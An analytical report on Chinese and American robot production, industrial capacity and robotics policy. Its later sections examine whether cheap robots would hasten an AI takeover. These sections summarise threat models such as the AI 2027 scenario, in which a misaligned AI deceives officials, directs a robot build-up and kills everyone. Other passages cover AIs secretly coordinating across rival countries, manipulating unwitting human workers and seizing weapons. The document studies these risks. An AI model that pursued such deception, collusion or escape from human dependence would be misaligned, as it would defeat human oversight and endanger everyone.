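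Electricity supply is slow to expand, so yearly additions matter as much as the total. China added more than 500 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 and the United States about 50. Much of this was solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their maximum, so growth in electricity use is a fairer comparison. That year, use rose by about 500 terawatt-hours in China, roughly as much as Germany generates in a year, and by about 100 in the United States.

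Neither China nor the United States is adding electricity supply fast enough for an industrial explosion. In Binder's fastest scenario, electricity supply doubles in about four years once construction delays are included. To match that, China would have to add about five times as much each year as it does now, and the United States 11 times as much.

America's weakness in machine tools is mostly in high-precision machines. Sun (2026), in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?*, finds that the United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion of machine tools it used in 2025. Replacing those imports could require raising American output by as much as 83 percent. Sun couldn't confirm that any American company makes precision grinders, or grinders for small gears, in volume, and robot gearbox makers depend on machines like these. Japan and Germany are strong in them, which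 is the main reason the two countries matter more to a robot build-up than their size suggests.

### Robots made outside China

Companies outside China have big plans for humanoids but have made very few. IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. If Chinese companies shipped 95 to 97 percent of them, everyone else shipped about 750 to 1,250. Omdia estimated that Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025 (Chan 2026, *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*).

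| Company | Output so far | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | A few hundred at most in 2025; no figure published for 2026 | About 20,000 a week, in late 2027 at the earliest |
| Figure | A few hundred at most in 2025 | 12,000 a year from its first production line |
| Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics | Small numbers | 30,000 a year by 2028 |
| Agility | 150–500 a year | 10,000 a year |

Excluding Tesla's, these plans add up to 52,000 robots a year, about as many as the world is likely to make in 2026. Hyundai is South Korean but plans to build its robots in the United States. At the rate IDC counted in early 2026, Chinese makers would ship about as many robots in eight months as Hyundai aims to build in a year.

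If Tesla's plan worked, it would change how the United States compares with China. The company has started early production of its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, where it used to build two of its car models. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that most of a line designed for a million robots a year is already in place. Elon Musk, Tesla's CEO, said in October that reaching that rate would take at least a year because parts of the design were still changing. He expects to deliver robots to outside companies around the end of 2027.

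Tesla's robot still has serious problems. Musk listed its AI, electromechanical design and reliability, including keeping a robot from wearing out after a month. A Tesla engineer said the hand was one of the hardest parts and the reliability of the custom gears was still a concern. Tesla also lacks training data, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks. Those robots would add little industrial labour at first, much like the Chinese humanoids that now collect data.

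Tesla's third-quarter financial report gives no figures for Optimus output, orders or sales, and leaves the space for production capacity blank, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). Musk said that Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that the slowest supplier will set the pace. That is a good reason to doubt that Tesla will make a million robots a year by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that the world makes only enough reducers for about half a million simple humanoids a year, and Optimus has much more complicated hands. Tesla would have to create a large gear industry as well as fill its own factory. Its long-term aim is to make ten million robots a year in Texas.

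Japan and Germany matter more for industrial arms and parts than for humanoids. American installations of industrial robots rose 12 percent in 2025, and most of the robots came from abroad. Japan's FANUC and Yaskawa have announced investments to expand in the United States. This expansion would help more with ordinary factory automation than with humanoids.

### What the United States is doing about robots

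US robot policy combines a ban on new foreign models, the threat of tariffs, and a lot of military spending. The country has no national plan for building robots in large numbers.

The ban comes from the Federal Communications Commission, which has to authorise most electronic devices before companies can import or sell them. Since 28 July 2026 it has refused to authorise new models of foreign-made humanoids, four-legged robots and other mobile ground robots. FCC (2026) justifies the ban by arguing that hackers or foreign governments could take control of the robots or use them to spy on people, and that relying on foreign supplies is itself a security risk. Shops can still import and sell models that the commission has already authorised. The ban doesn't affect robots that people already own, or purchases by the federal government.

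The definition of "foreign" is surprisingly strict. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a briefing from a law firm, explains that a robot counts as American only if it passes two tests:

1. A company must manufacture it in the United States.
2. American components must make up more than 65 percent of the total cost of its components, rising to 75 percent in 2029.

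If a humanoid contains $30,000 of components, more than $19,500 worth must be American. Japanese reducers and German screws count as foreign, just as Chinese ones do. A company could assemble a humanoid in California and still be unable to sell it if too much of the component value is foreign.

Companies whose robots fail the test can ask the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, for an exemption. They must apply by 1 January 2028 and say how many people they will hire, how much factory space they will add and how much they will invest. The exemption gives the government a way to push manufacturers to move production to America. Officials could also use it to let Hyundai sell American-built robots with Korean parts.

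The ban will probably slow the growth of America's humanoid fleet over the next few years, because buyers can't get the newest Chinese models and American makers can't yet replace them. It harms factories much less because it doesn't cover fixed industrial robots, which do most of factories' robotic work. Chinese makers will lose future American sales, but an analyst quoted by Chan expects no material effect on China's progress, given its home market and other export markets.

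On 28 October 2026, President Trump declared that imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts threatened national security. *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* (Stan, 2026) reports that he ordered trade talks and set no tariffs for now. Officials have 180 days, until late April 2027, to report back. If the talks fail, he could impose tariffs or quotas, or set up a programme to encourage investment in American factories.

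Broad tariffs could easily backfire. An American company that wants to make reducers has to import precision grinders, so a tariff on industrial machinery would make it more expensive to replace Chinese parts. Exempting machines that the United States doesn't make would avoid most of this problem.

Most US government money for robotics goes to military systems. Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026 and a further $53.6 billion for autonomous systems and drones in 2027. Congress may provide less. According to the article, the Pentagon funds early research and specialised military machines but isn't supposed to help companies scale up commercial production. American researchers and companies were still asking for a national robotics strategy in September.

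### If good robot control arrives everywhere at once

If a developer released a model that could control robots in most factory work, and anyone could download it, China would benefit most at first. Many of its two million industrial robots would become more useful, and its suppliers could expand quickly.

China's share of humanoid production would probably fall, though. China makes about a third of the world's vehicles, so if every country converted car plants at a similar pace and could get the parts, its share of robots would also move towards a third. American companies could convert their first plants in less than a year.

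The supply of parts, especially magnets and reducers, would slow that process. China's rivals would also have to keep pace with an economy that invests more. In the simple growth model from earlier, that higher investment put China about one doubling further ahead. China already generates 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States, and an extra doubling would make that nearly five times. The model relies on an assumed investment rate and American data, so this isn't a forecast, but it suggests that China's lead wouldn't fade by itself once everyone had the same software.

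A shortage of AI chips is the likeliest thing to slow China down in this case, especially if each robot needed a powerful model.

High American wages would also help the United States. Robots would pay for themselves much sooner there than in China, so companies would be very eager to buy them. Importing them from China would be quickest, but the FCC now forbids this for new models. If the government lifted the ban, the United States could have a large fleet years before it could build one itself.

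### If American companies have it first

Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a country that starts two years before an equal rival will have four times its output. However, the United States wouldn't start as China's equal. The head start it would need to catch up is:

head start = doubling time × log₂(China's output ÷ rival's output)

For example, China makes four times as many machine tools as the United States, by value. If the United States doubled its output every year, it would need two years to match China's current output. The table shows the same calculation for the other industries, and for the United States together with Japan, South Korea and Germany.

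| Industry | Head start needed by America alone | Needed by all four countries |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 3.5 years | 1.9 years |
| Machine tools | 2 years | none |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8 years | 5 months |
| Electricity | 1.3 years | 8 months |

These times are optimistic for America because they assume that growth immediately reaches one doubling a year and that China doesn't grow in the meantime. In practice, electricity would take longer than a year to double at first, and Chinese factories could keep expanding with human workers and less capable robots.

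A one-year lead would therefore probably leave China with the larger fleet. With a lead of two or three years, America and its allies could plausibly overtake it, as long as they could still get magnets. China would have a strong reason to withhold them once it noticed the buildup. America alone would probably need a lead of more than three years.

If China then got equally good robot control, America would still tend to keep its lead, because two economies that double at the same rate keep the same relative size. But China's higher investment might let it catch up again.

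The United States would also find it hard to keep a lead of more than a year in AI. Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones, and the lead would end immediately if an American company published its model.

### If trade between the blocs stops

China would probably lead for the first few years, because it makes nearly all the parts for simple robots. Its rivals would have to ration their stocks of magnets while they built up their own supply.

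China would have shortages of its own. It would lose access to Japanese and German machine tools, which would slow its expansion of parts factories, and it would have to rely on its own AI chips. It also imports most of its iron ore, more than half of it from Australia, an American ally. If Australia stopped selling, China's huge lead in steel would shrink, though Brazil might keep selling it ore, and China could use its stockpiles and scrap steel.

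After those first years, the outcome depends heavily on whether America's allies stay on its side. Together, the four countries make slightly more machine tools than China and about three-quarters as many vehicles. With Taiwan and the Netherlands, they would also have the best chips and chipmaking machines. They could plausibly catch up with China in the 2030s. America alone would be short of precision grinders, reducers and memory chips as well as magnets, and China could stay ahead for much longer.

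American policy doesn't yet support the kind of allied bloc the United States would need. The FCC's rule counts parts from allied countries as foreign, which encourages companies to move production from Japan or Germany to the United States. This would make America safer if it had to manage alone, but duplicating factories that its allies already have takes time and money.

### The case that China won't win

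China's lead in humanoids may matter less than it appears to. Most of today's robots aren't suited to factory work, and makers depend heavily on subsidies and on buyers in entertainment and research. If useful robots take longer to arrive than investors expect, many Chinese makers could go bankrupt and suppliers could cancel their expansion plans. One supplier, Leaderdrive, has already postponed an expansion. An American company that solved robot control could then design a better robot without first paying for years of unneeded machines.

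China's solar industry gives some reason to doubt this. China built far more factories than it needed and many companies lost money, but it ended up making most of the world's panels. Bankrupt robot makers would also leave behind engineers, suppliers and factories that the surviving companies could use.

A better argument is that AI will matter more than factories. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power. If AI could design robots, plan factories and solve production problems, the country might grow faster than its industrial size suggests. American companies could also sell their AI to factories in allied countries, so they wouldn't have to build everything in the United States. Whether this is enough depends on how quickly AI can turn designs into physical machines.

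### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a more extreme outcome is possible, in which the country that leads in AI eventually produces over 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative and leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop that country.

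His main argument is about superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. America's economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and that ratio would stay the same if both grew 2 percent a year. But once machines can do all the work, a country can use its output to make more workers and researchers, who produce more output and better technology. The growth rate then rises as the economy gets larger, so the larger country grows faster and pulls further ahead.

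Davidson illustrates this with the equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is time, and k sets how strongly size affects growth. At any moment, the growth rate is k times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one economy starts at 200 and grows at a rate of 10 percent, while another starts at 100 and grows at 5 percent:

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
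|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| 5 | 400 | 133 | 3 |
| 9 | 2,000 | 182 | 11 |

After ten years, the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth down.

The argument is weaker if other countries trade freely with one another, because they then grow like a single large economy. A country with 25 percent of world output, like the United States, would fall behind the other 75 percent. It would need to start with more than half of world output to pull ahead.

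Davidson thinks a country that leads in AI could produce more than half of world output. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take America's share to about 70 percent. He presumably multiplies the ratio of America's output to the rest of the world's by eight, since multiplying its 25 percent share by eight would give 200 percent. He adds that China could also pass 50 percent if it led in AI, especially if developing superintelligence required a massive industrial build-up. The same calculation would raise China's share from about 17 percent to just over 60 percent.

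Whether China's industry could help it take the lead in AI itself depends on what limits AI progress. It could help if the main limits were power stations, data-centre buildings and electrical equipment. If the main limit were advanced chips, China's steelworks and car plants wouldn't help much. If better algorithms were enough, a country could develop superintelligence before the size of its industry made any difference.

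No country can make everything it needs, so leaving the world trading system would be expensive. Davidson imagines all countries' output temporarily falling to a third. He thinks a leading country might accept this if growth were fast enough for it to recover within weeks or months. It could also cut its trade links gradually, or threaten to cut them to get better terms.

### Would other countries copy the technology?

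Davidson finds the spread of technology a much more convincing objection. Copying a technology is often easier than inventing it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than America in the twentieth century. Other countries could learn from published results, train their AI on the outputs of a leading model, or buy a robot and take it apart.

He also expects American AI companies to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. For example, American AI would tell German workers how to build robots with German machines, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany too. To stop this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales.

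In Binder's model, an economy's growth rate depends on its methods and how much it reinvests, so the economies of a large country and a small one with the same technology double equally fast. The larger country pulls ahead only if its technology improves faster, and other countries can copy that technology.

Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way is for America and its allies, which already produce more than half of world output, to extend their controls on AI chips and leave authoritarian countries behind. A bloc led by China could do the same if China led in AI.

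### Could a lead in AI outweigh industrial size?

Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that copying would be too slow, because spying, leaks and reverse engineering all happen at human speed. If one country were making progress 100 times faster than normal, its rivals might still need months or years to copy a product, which would be obsolete by then. There would also be fewer secrets to steal from people, because AI systems in a data centre would be doing the research.

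Davidson answered that rivals would have AI too, so their copying would also speed up. Kokotajlo agreed this would help countries with equally good AI, but thought being even six months behind could be disastrous. He argued that China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead if nobody attacked it or imposed an embargo. He compared a six-month lead during such rapid progress to a 50-year lead in military technology.

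Davidson accepted that copying might well be too slow while AI was improving that fast. But he pointed out that AI progress might level off while the industrial explosion still had years to run, giving other countries time to catch up. He also thought companies with rare skills, such as the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with a rival. Kokotajlo thought superintelligent AI could get around such a company, for example by buying it, hiring its staff or hacking it. China's magnet makers would be in a similar position to ASML.

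Their disagreement is largely about how fast machines can multiply. The table shows how much an economy would grow during a six-month lead.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

The United States produces a quarter of world output. To reach half in six months while other countries' output stayed constant, it would have to triple its output, which means doubling it about every four months. To reach half in the same time, China would have to double its output about every two and a half months. Israel, which produces only about half a percent of world output, would have to double every three or four weeks.

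Kokotajlo thinks growth that fast is possible. He puts the chance that superintelligent AI could develop something like nanotechnology within three months at between 5 and 50 percent, and Davidson agrees that it is above 5 percent. Ordinary factories are much slower, with even Binder's central estimate being a doubling time of four to eight months. At that rate, a six-month lead would multiply output by 1.7 to 2.8, which is about enough for America to match China's electricity generation but far too little to match its steel output.

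## Would cheap and plentiful robots bring an AI takeover closer?

Cheap and plentiful robots would probably bring forward the date when AI systems could survive without people. They would have less effect on how soon AI systems could seize power, because people might do the physical work for the AI systems, knowingly or not. China's current robots are too few and too limited to change either date much, but its factories could matter a great deal in the 2030s if robots become reliable.

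### What AI systems would need to survive alone

In an essay of January 2026, Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition includes the equipment behind the AI, from chips and power stations to the robots that maintain them. She describes several kinds of work that the machines would have to do:

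1. Keep the existing data centres running, by repairing and eventually replacing the power supply and the buildings.
2. Make the software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips.
3. Make more chips, which means mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the circuits, and building new data centres and power stations.
4. Find new materials and energy sources as the old ones run out, and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

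An AI that knew how to do all this would also need machines in place to do it, and it would lack them at the power stations if people still did every repair there. Cotra expects only a short delay between the technology working and its deployment. She doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would hold up automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because the companies are keen to automate and face few rules.

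An AI that killed everyone would lose its electricity unless it had enough robots to keep power stations running. It wouldn't need to run every industry from the first day, but it would have to rebuild the missing ones before its existing equipment wore out. If a tenth of its chips failed each year, half would still work after six and a half years. Power stations would need maintenance much sooner, and no suppliers would be left to send spare parts. So an AI that accepted a large risk could act before it was fully self-sufficient, but it would still need a lot of robots.

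In her debate with Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. If each robot replaced four people, as Binder assumes, replacing 30 million people would take 7.5 million robots. That is about 100 times the number of humanoids in the world at the end of 2026. If the robots worked at half a person's speed, it would take 15 million.

### Seizing power and keeping it

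Coefficient Giving cites Cotra for the claim that any lasting AI takeover would require self-sufficiency. Cotra makes the narrower claim that AI systems would need to be self-sufficient to outlive people, but not necessarily to rule them.

The narrower claim, that an AI could seize power without first replacing human workers with robots, is more convincing. Human dictators rely on other people to grow food and repair power stations. They need enough people to obey them, and an AI that controlled a government's communications, money and weapons might get the same obedience. It would then need robots only for jobs that people refused to do.

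Keeping power is harder, because workers who understood what had happened could strike, sabotage equipment or cut off a data centre's electricity. Each job a robot takes over reduces the workers' leverage. Cotra thinks the danger grows a lot once AI systems need only thousands or hundreds of people. At that point, a small group of coerced or willing people could be enough to do the remaining work. Coefficient Giving's research questions include whether people could deliberately keep AI systems dependent on them.

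Robots that replace soldiers and police could matter before robots that replace miners. A ruler's orders can fail because soldiers refuse to carry them out, and robots wouldn't refuse. Enforcing orders would also take far fewer robots than running an economy. Coefficient Giving says that robotic systems far short of an army could already pose catastrophic risks.

Planned Obsolescence describes three milestones in automating an industry. The industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can barely keep it going without people, "parity" when losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. Cotra argues that once the whole industry that produces AI reaches supremacy, countries will also depend on fully automated armed forces, so AI systems could trivially take over if they had that goal. Self-sufficiency needs only something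 like adequacy, so it could come well before supremacy.

### When will AI stop needing people?

Cotra and Lee debated this question in June 2026. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and in January she thought it might come within five. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He sees less than a 10 percent chance that it arrives within 20 years, and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never does.

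They disagree less about software than these numbers suggest. Lee had already written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI were clever enough within ten years, but he thought it wouldn't have enough bodies to operate. His doubts are mostly about machines, so China's robot output is relevant to them.

Lee expects robots to spread slowly because he has seen promising ones do so before. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where the company Starship was delivering lunches with small wheeled robots that drove at four miles an hour. They worked so well that he wrote an article predicting they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still uncommon. He isn't sure why, but he suspects that maintenance takes too much human labour and that the profits are small. He also cites Waymo. Ten years ago, its self-driving cars could handle about 99 percent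 of situations, but nobody could predict how long the remaining 1 percent would take.

Delivery robots and self-driving cars show how slowly a business can grow when its product has to be cheaper than a person on a bicycle or satisfy regulators. Self-sufficient AI systems would only have to keep themselves going, so they could use robots that were slow, expensive and dangerous to stand near. However, somebody would have to build millions of these robots first, and companies rarely do that at a loss. China is a partial exception, since subsidies and state-owned buyers already support humanoids that don't pay for themselves.

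Cotra expects faster progress partly because companies are trying to automate physical work at the same time as software work. She also expects AI to become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks. Programmers once needed a separate method for each skill, such as arithmetic or chess, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from broad training. She thinks general-purpose robots could learn physical skills similarly.

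In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, she describes how this might happen. Probably in the early 2030s, AI will beat the best human experts at everything they can do remotely. It could then use human labour to build robots. Within a year or two, those robots might be doing all the work needed to make more AI, including mining the raw materials and repairing the chip factories.

### Which of Lee's reasons does China's output answer?

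China's output mainly addresses Lee's doubts about the number of robots. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all of a person's physical abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. The table shows how long it would take to build fleets of different sizes if production were 100,000 a year at the end of 2026, as China's industry ministry expects, and no robots wore out.

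| Humanoids in the world | Production doubles every 9 months | Production doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | end of 2031 | early 2033 |
| 100 million | spring 2034 | mid-2036 |
| 1 billion | late 2036 | late 2039 |

Using the research firms' lower counts would make each date 9 to 12 months later. Production probably won't keep doubling this fast unless robots become useful enough to cause a sudden jump in demand, and the larger fleets would require an enormous expansion in reducer production.

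The table doesn't disprove Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years, because he counts from when a good prototype exists. But Chinese companies are building factories and training suppliers before anyone has that prototype. If a good design arrived in 2032, makers could switch existing production lines to it instead of starting from almost nothing. That could take several years off his estimate.

China has also largely answered Lee's doubts about price. He imagines a prototype that might cost a million dollars, while the average humanoid now sells for about $30,000. But he worries just as much about robots that break down after a week. The next table shows why it matters how long robots last, assuming that each one costs $30,000, runs continuously and is scrapped when it fails.

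| Robot lasts | Cost per hour of work | Working robots that 10 million new ones a year could sustain |
|---|---|---|
| One week | $179 | 190,000 |
| One month | $41 | 830,000 |
| One year | $3.40 | 10 million |
| Three years | $1.10 | 30 million |

Owners would repair most robots instead of scrapping them, so the true costs would be lower. But repairs take labour. If every robot broke down once a week and took another robot a full day to fix, robots would spend about a seventh of their time repairing each other. Lee accepts that AI systems could cope with weekly breakdowns if they needed only a thousand robots, but they couldn't easily do so if they needed tens of millions.

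Mass production may make robots more durable, because makers with thousands of robots in use soon learn which parts fail. Makers have learned less from China's fleet than might be expected from its size, because many of the robots perform for audiences or train in controlled rooms, which wears the joints less than foundry work.

Building more robots wouldn't directly improve their hands. Cotra wants to know whether a company could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If it could, the problem is cost, and Chinese manufacturers are very good at reducing costs. If nobody knows how to build one at any price, producing more of today's hands won't help much. Lee himself suggests that clumsy hands might be good enough if engineers fitted machines with bigger knobs.

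Making more robots in China would help least with the last 1 percent of tasks, because a second robot can't do a job that the first one couldn't. If AI systems depend on the work of 30 million people today and robots take over 99 percent of it, the rest would still require at least 300,000 people. It would require more in practice, because the work is scattered and each mine would need somebody on site. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand people could be enough to support millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more people, possibly millions.

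Lee's number may be too high for an economy that exists only to support AI. Such an economy could close every mine that supplies jewellers or kitchen makers, and get much of its metal from scrap. But this smaller economy would still have some old, awkward equipment that no robot could repair.

### Could AI learn to make chips without the experts?

Lee's other reason is tacit knowledge, which experienced workers have but have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

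Cotra replies that AI companies need far more chips than TSMC can make, so there will be a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge. She also argues that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts the incentive is that strong. He expects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work, and that replacing the remaining staff might save on salaries without producing many more chips.

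China's robot makers can't supply this knowledge, and its chip industry has only part of it. SMIC is still well behind TSMC, but that is weak evidence for Lee's argument, because export controls also hold SMIC back. AI systems trying to survive could settle for older kinds of chips, which China already makes in huge quantities. The systems would run more slowly and use more electricity, but making these chips requires much less of the knowledge that only TSMC has.

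To help settle the argument, Cotra suggests listing every step in producing AI, from mines to data centres, and recording which steps still need a person. Repeating this survey each year would show whether the number of essential people was falling. This survey would be a better measure of AI's independence than the number of humanoids shipped.

### The robot build-up in AI 2027

Davidson and Hadshar think a faster industrial explosion would make an earlier AI takeover possible. Automated factories could give AI systems weapons and a way to survive without human workers. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Forethought's Davidson and Will MacAskill, suggests that having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology, presumably because an ordinary economy takes about 30 years to double. Even if this is only roughly right, whoever controlled the fastest-growing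 factories could soon have much better weapons than anyone else.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives a detailed example. It has two endings. In the one where the leading American company keeps racing, events happen in this order:

1. The company's AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent, with goals that conflict with people's.
2. The American government deploys it throughout the armed forces and among policymakers, largely for fear of falling behind China.
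3. Officials come to rely on it so heavily that they are very unlikely to shut it down.
4. The AI directs a rapid industrial build-up, including large numbers of robots.
5. Once there are enough robots to replace human workers, it kills everyone and continues to expand.

The AI gains most of its political power before the robots arrive. Until step 4 is complete, it has to keep people alive and cooperative, which gives them time to discover the deception and perhaps stop it. Step 4 would be shorter in a country that could already make millions of robots a year, so people there would have less time to do this.

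Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he expects the build-up to take about a year. He starts from the conversion of American factories to aircraft production in the Second World War and guesses that superintelligent AI could manage such a change about five times faster. He reasons that the best industrialists already work several times faster than their rivals, so human ability can't be close to the limit. He adds that grass doubles in size every few weeks, so nothing in physics rules out machines that multiply as quickly.

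The comparison with grass doesn't show what factories could do in their first year. Even better managers would have to wait for gear-cutting machines to be made and installed. Scott Alexander, who worked on the AI 2027 scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that he is sceptical of its speed too. He cites Ford's wartime Willow Run factory, which was producing a bomber every hour three years after the government asked for it. The scenario assumes that AI could do something similar in one year.

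Alexander refers readers to Todd for the number of robots this implies, but Todd's estimate of a billion a year looks far too high. The build-up in *AI 2027* would therefore probably take longer than a year, though China's factories would make it quicker than starting a robot industry from nothing.

### Takeover routes that need few robots

An AI could persuade or pay people to do physical work for it. Many would not know they were helping with a takeover, because building a factory for an AI company looks like any other construction job. Kokotajlo expects millions of paid workers to do most of the early building in his scenario, with AI coaching them through their phones. Coefficient Giving notes that a few people have already formed emotional bonds with AI systems and tried to carry out what they took to be the systems' wishes. Alexander thinks AI could become more persuasive than any human,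 but that the scenario doesn't require this, since governments and investors would have their own reasons to help.

This route depends on the AI keeping its plans secret. People will build factories for an AI that seems to be curing diseases, but many would stop if they found out that it planned to replace them. An AI with its own robots could keep building after people discovered its plans.

An AI could also use existing weapons and infrastructure to take over. If a government gave AI authority over its armed forces, the AI would already have machines to use and wouldn't need humanoids. Denain and Rivière calculate that, if current trends continue, the world could have about 312 million civilian and military drones by 2031. People still have to maintain and supply most military equipment, so controlling weapons could help an AI seize power much more than it could help it survive without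 people.

New biological technology might eventually replace robots. Cotra thinks superintelligent AI could direct laboratory research into tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and that this could lead to self-sufficient AI sooner than factories full of robots would. Lee agrees that sufficiently clever AI would probably find such a technology, but thinks it could take decades. He points out that engineers have built aircraft that fly much faster than birds, but still can't build a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. If Cotra is right, counting robots would give little warning of a takeover.

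Holden Karnofsky argues more generally in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* that everyone on Earth should worry if a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He says the same should apply to a large population of AIs without bodies. Unlike people on another planet, however, AI systems in a data centre would need Earth's power stations.

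A scientist at RAND, an American policy research organisation, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction would be harder to cause than many people assume. According to The Sociable's summary of RAND's view, an AI would need, among other things, to have extinction as its goal, to be able to act in the physical world, and to survive without human maintenance. Human helpers or capable robots could act for it in the physical world, but human helpers couldn't free it from needing human maintenance. An AI seeking extinction would therefore need robots much more than one seeking political control.

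### Whose robots, and where?

Most of the world's robots are in China, while American companies have most of the computing power and probably the most capable AI. An AI in an American data centre can't use a robot in a Chinese factory unless something connects the two.

Trade is the most ordinary way for American AI to end up running Chinese robots. In the first half of 2026, Chinese makers exported roughly a sixth of the world's new humanoids. America's ban on new foreign robot models will reduce exports to the United States, but other countries can still buy Chinese robots and run American AI on them.

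The two countries could also cooperate, or their AI systems could do so without permission. In a video version of *AI 2027* by 80,000 Hours, the American and Chinese AIs secretly coordinate. They encourage an arms race so that people will give them more power, then arrange a peace treaty that puts a single new AI in charge of both countries. An American AI could gain access to Chinese factories this way even if the United States imported no Chinese robots.

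China could also lose control of an AI running on its own computers. Chinese developers are close enough behind American ones that a dangerous AI could be trained in China, where the robots already are. Chinese spies could instead steal an American model, as they do in early 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario. If the stolen model had hidden goals, the theft would bring it much closer to the world's largest robot fleet. Poor security could also let outsiders take control of networked robots, whoever owns them.

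MERICS thinks that humanoid robots would suit the Chinese government's aims of replacing a shrinking workforce, filling gaps in surveillance and modernising the armed forces. An AI that controlled surveillance and military robots would have a much better chance of holding power than one that controlled the same number of warehouse robots.

Rivalry between China and the United States may speed up a takeover more than the robots China has already built. Kokotajlo argues that if China built a self-multiplying robot economy and the United States didn't, the United States would lose any war between them. In Alexander's example, an economy grows 50 percent a year with full automation and 25 percent with half-hearted automation. After five years, the first would be 7.6 times its original size and the second three times. Each government would fear falling that far behind, so it would find it hard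 to keep people in jobs that robots could do, even if those people were a safeguard against AI.

China's factories add to this pressure. An American government that saw China making millions of capable robots would have a strong reason to give its own AI more factories and fewer restrictions. China would have reason to do the same if it thought American AI was ahead. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might lose the race to AGI but still win the race to automate industry. That possibility would give both sides a reason to hurry.

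AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In this scenario, it would arrive in 2030 if they did not intervene. The delay would give researchers ten more years to make AI safe, but it would also give manufacturers ten more years to build robots. At the growth rates above, there could be a billion humanoids by 2040. Superintelligent AI would then need people much less from the day it arrived, so its safety would depend far more on what researchers had learned during the delay.
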